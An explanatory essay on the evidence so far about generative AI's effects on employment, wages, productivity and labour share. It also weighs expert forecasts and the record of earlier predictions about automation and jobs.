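Denmark has the most detailed data on people who use AI at work. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how earnings changed for chatbot users and similar non-users. The difference was close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Even daily users and people who reported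 large productivity gains earned no more.

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations has also fallen in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots, even those that also paid for the tools and training. This is the strongest evidence against the view that AI caused the American decline, because it relies on records of who adopted AI rather than guesses about what AI could do.

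The study has three weaknesses. First, the comparison group used AI too, since about 40% of workers at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots had used them on the job. Second, if employers everywhere cut junior hiring because they expected better AI, comparing adopters with non-adopters would not reveal it. Third, the records end in December 2024, when the best models could complete software tasks of an hour or less. Some American research has found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted AI, but it infers adoption from the skills firms ask for in job advertisements, which may miss firms that give chatbots to existing staff.

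Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a similar conclusion about American unemployment in July 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). He found that unemployment had not risen, relative to workers in less exposed jobs, among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude. The national rate was 4.2% in June, and McCrory did not expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year. This contradicts the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at least about timing. Anthropic might prefer the public to believe that AI eliminates few jobs, but Amodei has been saying the opposite.

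The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) counts new unemployment insurance claims by the claimant's former occupation. It showed no statewide surge from AI-exposed occupations through May 2026, and the latest three-month average, in September, fell by 4.4% to 49,900 claims. But claims rose and stayed high among college-educated workers in exposed occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. These increases could reflect AI or the technology industry's cutbacks after its pandemic expansion, which were concentrated among the same people.

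### Layoffs and missing hires

Unemployment claims measure layoffs. People who leave university and can't find a first job usually have too little work history to claim, so the California tracker could stay flat while entry-level hiring collapsed. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a Dallas Fed study, finds this kind of change in the household survey. Fewer young people were moving straight from outside the workforce into exposed jobs, and layoffs were not the main cause of the drop in their employment. If that whole drop had turned into unemployment, it would have raised the national rate by only about 0.1 percentage points since late 2022, Fort Worth Inc. reports.

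McCrory and the payroll studies can both be right, because the national unemployment rate could be 4.2% even if people trying to enter a few occupations were having serious trouble. Mass replacement of experienced staff would have pushed the rate higher, and no study has found it.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and the starting date

It is harder to tell whether AI caused the fall in hiring. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, which discourages hiring, in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Technology firms had also hired unusually many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to remove such influences by comparing occupations that differed in exposure to AI but were otherwise alike. The table shows how far employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth between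 November 2022 and June 2026, in two sets of firms.

| Adjusted for | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points | 19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates make little difference to the relative fall in young workers' employment, but the measure of sensitivity to rates behind this result comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may fit office work badly. Using another method, Tucker found that interest-rate changes might explain up to a quarter of the fall through mid-2025. The employment gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, so rates probably explain less than half of it.

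Adjusting for education cuts the estimate by half or more, and with all three adjustments neither figure is clearly different from zero. If the pandemic damaged students' schooling, or if employers now want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller figures are closer to AI's effect. If AI is replacing the knowledge people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure. The payroll data can't show which is true.

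The starting date matters because exposed jobs did well in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young workers' employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Researchers who measured from mid-2020 would attribute the whole fall to AI, though 13 points of it only reversed the earlier rise. By November 2022 the gap was back to its pre-pandemic level. The other 17 points came later, and the end of the pandemic boom can't easily explain them. Other researchers, however, have found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT.

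*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares the recent decline in young workers' employment with the declines after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. Employment among 22–24-year-olds in exposed industries recently fell by about 16% relative to other industries and to workers aged 35–44. The equivalent decline after the earlier recessions was 15–18%, so a decline of this size and shape can occur without AI.

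In both earlier episodes, exposed industries cut older workers too, but this time employment of older workers held up. That fits AI replacing junior work, but it also fits a hiring freeze without a recession, which hurts people who don't yet have a job. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) finds that the general drop in job openings explains the largest part of young workers' troubles between April 2023 and December 2025, and that demand for AI-related jobs explains a meaningful share, particularly for new graduates.

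The size of the decline also depends on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's estimate is uncertain enough that the true gap could be zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Most of the discrepancy is in education, health care and public administration, and revisions to the survey's population weights account for part of it. Meng and Chen estimate 12% from the household survey with one method and 2% with another.

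Payroll, tax and survey records all show that young people have found it harder to get jobs exposed to AI since 2022. How much of this AI caused is much less certain. AI likely had some effect, because the gap kept widening through mid-2026 and is linked to automated uses of AI, but an estimate of 19% for AI alone is probably too high.

### Pay

The evidence on wages is thinner and mixed. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) quotes a study that finds slower wage growth after 2022 in occupations exposed to AI. By 2026, full exposure was associated with wages about 8% lower than no exposure. Graduates are more likely to work in exposed jobs, which accounts for about 28% of the recent fall in the college premium, the extra pay that graduates earn over other workers. The study does not show that AI caused the slowdown.

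Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base salaries between jobs more and less exposed to AI, in any age group. Their data leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in technology and finance. The Dallas Fed found that pay grew faster in industries with high exposure. Average weekly pay had risen by 7.5% nationally since autumn 2022, by 8.5% in the most exposed industries and by 16.7% in computer systems design, according to The Dallas Express.

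Averages like these can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a software firm employs seven senior developers at $100,000 each and three juniors at $60,000 each, so average pay is $88,000. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises 8% to $95,000. A fall in entry-level hiring would make pay in exposed industries look stronger than it is. Salaries also adjust slowly, because employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff.

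Economists' models of automation predict that wages will at first rise for people whose remaining tasks become more valuable, and the Dallas Fed interprets its figures this way. It argues that experience now pays more in exposed occupations because AI can reproduce what people learn from textbooks more easily than what they learn on the job. The change in who gets hired could produce the same figures, so they support that view only weakly.

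### Why automating tasks need not remove jobs

About ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. He was largely right about the technology. Chicago Booth Review reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet the country has a shortage of radiologists.

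The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu explain this kind of outcome in their book *Messy Jobs* (2026). A job is a bundle of tasks that one person usually has to do together. A radiologist spots an abnormality, checks it against the patient's history, decides how urgent it is, tells the other doctors and signs the report. AI can take over the first task, but someone still has to do the rest, and that person needs to understand the scan. So whether automating a task removes a job depends on whether an employer can separate that task from the others.

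The Danish survey supports this account. Of the chatbot users who saved time, 85% said they spent it on other tasks in their job. Where employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, about 8% had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, such as checking AI's output, compared with about 17% where employers had promoted them. McCrory also notes that no job in the US occupational catalogue has all of its tasks done by Claude.

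However, bundling protects the occupation better than it protects each worker. Suppose a hospital has ten radiologists and AI saves each of them 30% of their time. The hospital would still need radiologists, but seven could do the work of ten, and it would need 43% more scans to keep all ten busy. An ageing population has been providing those extra scans, so the shortage of radiologists is partly due to rising demand. A small office with one bookkeeper can't reduce its staff in the same way, because it still needs someone to do the remaining work.

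Junior jobs are probably the easiest to unbundle. A law firm can take document summaries away from trainees without changing what its partners do, and it can recruit fewer trainees the next year instead of dismissing anyone. That would produce the pattern in the payroll data. It would also leave the firm with fewer experienced lawyers in ten years, a loss that won't appear in any current statistic.

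### Output, productivity and the share that workers receive

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1% over the three months, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). The government had raised its estimate because of stronger consumer spending and stronger business investment, which the construction of AI data centres is driving.

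Building a data centre adds to output during construction, whether or not anyone later uses the AI inside it. In an economy with an output of $30 trillion, spending $300 billion more on data centres than the year before adds one percentage point to growth if everything comes from domestic suppliers. If $200 billion of that goes on imported chips and servers, it adds only a third of a point. If spending then stays at the higher level, it adds nothing to growth the following year. A construction boom can therefore raise growth for a few years without making offices more productive.

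The headline figure doesn't separate data centres from other investment, but workers' estimates of the time they save suggest how much of it could come from using AI. Time saved with generative AI rose from almost nothing in late 2022 to 2.1% of working hours in August 2026. If workers turned every saved hour into output, AI would have added just under 0.6 points a year to output per hour. This estimate is probably too high, because people overestimate the time they save and spend some of it on leisure. But it leaves out AI programs that run without a worker. Unless those programs already do a great deal, most of the 4.3% must come from other things, including building data centres.

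The productivity figures are consistent with this. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. AI could have contributed half a percentage point without the effect being visible, since quarterly productivity often moves by more than that for temporary reasons.

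US employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). That figure is lower than the conventional labour share of 60% mainly because it leaves out the earnings of self-employed people and counts taxes and the wear on equipment as part of total income.

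Automation would lower workers' share of income, but so would higher profits at a few large companies or the data-centre boom. AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and national accounts count that loss of value as part of gross income, so more spending on chips can shrink workers' share even if the chips replace nobody. The record low is consistent with AI replacing workers, but the evidence would be much stronger if the share were falling fastest in the industries that use AI most.

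### What a fast transformation would look like

Forecasts of rapid automation imply figures well outside the current range. The table compares the latest figures with what some of these forecasts require.

| Measure | Latest US figure | If AI transformed the economy quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 2.1% over the year | 5–8% a year for several years |
| Growth in total output | 4.3% annual rate, for one quarter | 15% a year in the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues for 2030 |
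| Employee pay as a share of income | 49.6% | Falling by about a point a year |
| Exposed workers' unemployment claims (California) | No statewide surge | Rising steadily, including among experienced staff |

The first row corresponds to the threshold for transformative AI that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal proposed. The third row assumes that machines take over a tenth of all paid work in five years and that firms keep spending the same share of their costs on each task. Employee pay would then drop from 49.6% to 44.6% of income. It would drop by less if the remaining human tasks became bottlenecks, because firms would spend a larger share on them.

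The signs may not appear together. If AI mostly helps people do more, output per hour could rise sharply while unemployment claims stay flat. If it replaces workers and other work doesn't grow quickly enough, claims would rise too. Productivity may also respond slowly, since firms can look less productive while they reorganise. Payroll records would probably show a wave of replacement first, because they appear monthly and distinguish experienced workers from new ones. Through June 2026, ADP's records showed workers of all ages leaving or losing their jobs at a lower rate than in 2022, in both the most and the least exposed occupations.

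## Expert forecasts and the record of earlier ones

The employment and productivity figures so far fit several very different futures, so researchers also ask people what they expect. Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed such survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts (AI company staff and policy researchers), 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The questions took about eight hours to answer.

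### Capable AI and an ordinary economy

Each person first divided 100% among three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. The table gives one or two examples from each description and the average answers.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
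| Moderate | Almost all five-day freelance software jobs; robots wash dishes as fast as people | 47.4% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, including all paralegal and clerical work | 14.0% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

They then forecast the US economy, first overall and then on the assumption that the rapid scenario comes true. These are the economists' median answers:

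| Measure | Latest figure at the time | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth of output | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour share of income | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Working hours that involve generative AI | 3.4% | 40% | 62% |

The economists' growth forecast for the rapid scenario would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than their overall forecast would. The AI experts expected faster growth, of 5.3% a year, but no group's median came near the 30% a year that counts as explosive growth. The economists' median for TFP growth in the rapid scenario is 2.5% a year by 2050, below the 3–5% threshold that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set for transformative AI. The typical economist therefore thinks AI could outperform people at most kinds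 of work without transforming the economy in that sense.

Much of the fall in participation comes from an ageing population, and the economists expect a participation rate of 59.2% by 2050 even in the slow scenario. Their forecast for the rapid scenario is 4.2 points lower. In today's adult population, that difference is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. The economists' forecast for unemployment in 2050 rises only from 5% to 6%, because people who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed.

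In written explanations summarised by Karger and colleagues, economists cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, as well as trade wars, ageing, and shortages of chips and power. Many were unsure of their answers. In the rapid scenario, their typical 80% range for 2050 was 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for participation.

Early data allow a rough check of one forecast. Economists' overall forecast was that 10.1% of working hours would involve generative AI by 2030, with 8.0% in the slow scenario and 24.2% in the rapid one. Harvard's tracker put the figure at 5.3% in August 2026. If it keeps rising by about a point a year, it will reach about 9% by 2030, between the slow and overall forecasts. The evidence for that growth rate is weak, because the 2024 starting figure is only a rough estimate.

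### What economists disagree about

Tom Cunningham, a researcher now at METR, argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this and found the opposite.

Economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is or about how much it would affect growth. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.4% without it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts are 2.5% and 2.7%. Now suppose two others both give rapid progress a 14% chance and expect growth of 2.4% without it, but one expects 2.5% with it and the other 6%. Their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 2.9%.

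Karger and colleagues split the total spread of economists' forecasts in a similar way. For growth in 2030, about 84% of the spread came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about what would happen in a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were. For participation in 2050, the two kinds of disagreement accounted for 39.7% and 0.2%.

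The result describes economists' opinions well, but it doesn't show that the speed of AI progress matters little. Disagreement about how likely each scenario is can only lead to different growth forecasts if economists expect growth to vary between scenarios, and most expect only small differences. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 are 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios. If they expected 30% growth after rapid progress, small disagreements about how likely rapid progress is would produce large differences in their forecasts.

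Respondents may also have understood the same scenario differently. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that one person could imagine AI just past the threshold for "rapid" and another far beyond it. The scenarios stop in 2030, so respondents had to decide for themselves what AI would be like in 2050.

### Are the forecasts too cautious?

Bayesian Investor (2026), one of the superforecasters, thinks many of the survey's forecasts are too low by a factor of about ten (*FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts*). In a sister survey, Bayesian Investor gave rapid progress a 49% chance and forecast US growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. At that rate, the economy would be about 260 times as large after 20 years, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5% a year.

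Bayesian Investor's main argument is that the usual delays in adoption apply to companies run by people. If AI can found and run new companies, it doesn't have to wait for old ones to reorganise, so assumptions about what AI can do and how fast it spreads are hard to separate beyond a few years. This goes further than Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker". The argument is most convincing for software and online media, where a new company needs little besides computing and customers. It is less convincing for new hospitals and banks, which need licences and people's trust however capable their staff are.

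Bayesian Investor also doubts that the sample is typical. Of the 2,209 AI industry professionals on the survey's list, 30 took part, and those who expect the largest effects may have been the least willing to leave their work for eight hours. About 3% of all invited experts finished the survey. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and continent, but they can't correct for differences in belief between those who answered and those who didn't. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known names, such as Nobel laureates, that the survey tried to recruit.

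The scenarios may also have set the wrong expectations. *Groupthink*, on the blog thinkingaides, objects that AI able to write a literature review like a good PhD student would not be "slow" progress. METR's software tests support this objection. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of all one-day freelance jobs, which would require a time horizon of about eight hours. The best published time horizon was a little over two hours when the survey began, and METR's November 2026 estimate was up to 27 hours. If METR's tests carried over to freelance work, AI would have met this part of the scenario four years early. They probably don't carry over fully, given how often agents still need help with real projects.

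In February 2026, a separate panel run by the same institute gave rapid progress a higher chance than Karger's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were almost the same. Economists may have well-thought-out reasons to expect slow effects whatever AI can do, or they may start from past growth and adjust too little. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the second explanation is possible, because the survey prominently displayed historical data beside each question.

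### Why AI researchers gave dates decades apart

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The median forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

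These answers contradict each other, because an occupation consists of tasks. Both questions were about what would be possible, so slow adoption can't explain the gap. The order of questions may explain part of it. Researchers in the second group first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then a job that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs probably reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind for the first group. People may also think of a surgeon's job as including responsibility and trust, which don't feel like tasks.

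Because a change of wording moved the median by 69 years, neither date is good evidence about when full automation will be possible. The change from the previous survey is more informative. In 2022 the two medians were 2060 and 2164, so they moved 13 and 48 years earlier in one year. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and many researchers evidently had not expected such fast progress.

### Amodei's forecast and how it has changed

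In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The five years end in May 2030, so the forecast could still come true. But unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and the US labour force is about 170 million. Reaching 10% by May 2030 would require about 10 million more unemployed people, or roughly 210,000 a month for almost four years. In the recession of 2008–2009 the number rose by about 350,000 a month, but for less than two years.

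Amodei's tone has changed several times since then. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on an essay in which he wrote that if progress continued at its past pace, which he called uncertain, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. In May he sounded more hopeful, according to Lichtenberg's *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026). He said that if AI does 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. He added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, so the economy might not adjust in time.

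In the hopeful version, clients buy enough extra work to keep everyone employed. If each worker produces ten times as much, clients must buy ten times as much. If prices fall in proportion to the labour needed and the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, clients would buy only about three times as much, and employment would fall by 68%.

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed how governments should respond if unemployment reached roughly 5%, 10% or an unprecedented level. The company said the technology might inherently cause some job loss but could not say how much. Its mildest scenario is half the lower end of the range Amodei gave in 2025. The scenarios are for planning and are not forecasts, but Anthropic has moved from one alarming forecast to a wide range without probabilities.

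### What the economists' letter adds

According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), within days nearly 2,000 people had signed *We Must Act Now*, the July 2026 statement about a transformation larger and much faster than the industrial revolution. They included 16 Nobel laureates and people from the political left and right. The organisers got this broad agreement by keeping the text vague.

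Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, went further in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, saying that AI may give societies only a few years to adapt, whereas steam, electricity and computers gave them decades. Andrew McAfee, who has written with Brynjolfsson about technology and work for years, refused to sign, partly because he did not expect an unprecedented transformation by 2030. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, on the blog geekway, he nevertheless agreed that AI would transform the economy.

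The economic commentator Noah Smith objected on policy grounds, arguing in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (Smith, 2026) that governments can't steer a technology because nobody knows in advance whether it will replace workers or help them. Brad DeLong commented on the essay that he would probably have signed, but was not convinced that the change would take 10 years rather than the 30 he considers usual since 1870.

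Economists also have different expectations about jobs, despite the agreement on the letter. Daron Acemoglu, who helped to revise the text before signing, told the newsletter *AI & Tech Brief* that he considers 10% job displacement within a decade likely (Guggenheim, 2026). He had earlier estimated that AI would raise productivity by only 0.66% over ten years. The two forecasts are compatible if AI replaces workers without doing their tasks much more cheaply, although he may have changed his mind since the first one. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month before the letter, eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains.

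### Four earlier forecasts

People have predicted several times that most work would end. Some were wrong about how machines would develop, some about how machines would affect jobs, and some about both.

| Forecast | The machines | The jobs |
|---|---|---|
| John Maynard Keynes, 1930 | Roughly right | Wrong |
| Triple Revolution memorandum, 1964 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Wrong | Roughly right |
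| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Roughly right | Wrong |

Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. That requires growth of 1.4–2.1% a year. Output per person in Britain and the United States has already grown at least fourfold. He also expected people to work about 15 hours a week, since most of their needs would be satisfied, but American employees still average about 34. As people became richer, they bought more goods and services, so employers kept needing their labour.

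"The Triple Revolution", a 1964 memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson signed by the chemist Linus Pauling and others, said that computers and self-regulating machines were creating almost unlimited capacity to produce with less and less labour. It called for the government to guarantee everyone an income. The computers of 1964 could do far less than the memorandum implied, and US productivity growth slowed in the 1970s. Unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969. Tax cuts and spending on the Vietnam War contributed to the fall, so it doesn't show on its own that automation was harmless.

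Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985 they could not reliably recognise a face or hold a conversation. Simon did not expect mass unemployment, because he thought people would keep the jobs in which their advantage over machines was greatest, such as manual work in untidy surroundings and face-to-face services. Many such jobs did survive, although the machines he expected to be able to do the others had not been developed.

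Hinton was right in 2016 that AI would soon read scans well, but wrong that hospitals could stop training radiologists. He told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Smith describes a boom in hiring and salaries for radiologists. Radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, the shortage would have started to get worse in about 2021.

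Keynes and Hinton both expected better machines to reduce the need for workers, but demand for goods and scans kept growing. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that predict the number of jobs directly from what AI can do. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a machine that could do all of a radiologist's work.

Forecasters of job loss also seem less accurate than they were, because people remember the dramatic failed predictions of the end of work and forget narrower ones that came true. AT&T's engineers, for example, correctly expected automatic switches to replace most telephone operators.

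### Forecasts of AI that proved too slow

Simon's error about machines was the usual kind in the twentieth century. Since about 2016, forecasters have more often underestimated AI on tests.

| Forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | AI would write good high-school essays by 2026 | Language models did so by 2023 |
| Professional forecasters, 2021 | A score of about 13% on a set of competition maths problems by June 2022 | 50% |
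| Superforecasters, 2022 | A 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind models reached one in July 2025 |

The first forecast comes from an earlier survey by Grace and colleagues. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, commissioned the second forecast and reported the result in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The best score was about 7% when the forecasters made their predictions. They expected it to double in a year, but it rose sevenfold.

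The third forecast comes from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also worked on Karger's survey. AI experts gave a gold-medal score an 8.6% chance, which was too low, and superforecasters gave it an even lower chance. In the newer survey, superforecasters again gave rapid progress the lowest chance of any group. Their record on mathematics is a reason to give rapid progress a higher chance than they did, but the rapid scenario also requires robots that can work in any home or factory, an ability that mathematics tests don't measure.

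Forecasts of how useful AI would be, by contrast, have often been too optimistic. Economists overestimated how much AI would help programmers in METR's first coding trial. In 2023, American firms overestimated how quickly they would adopt AI, though their more recent forecasts have been slightly too low.
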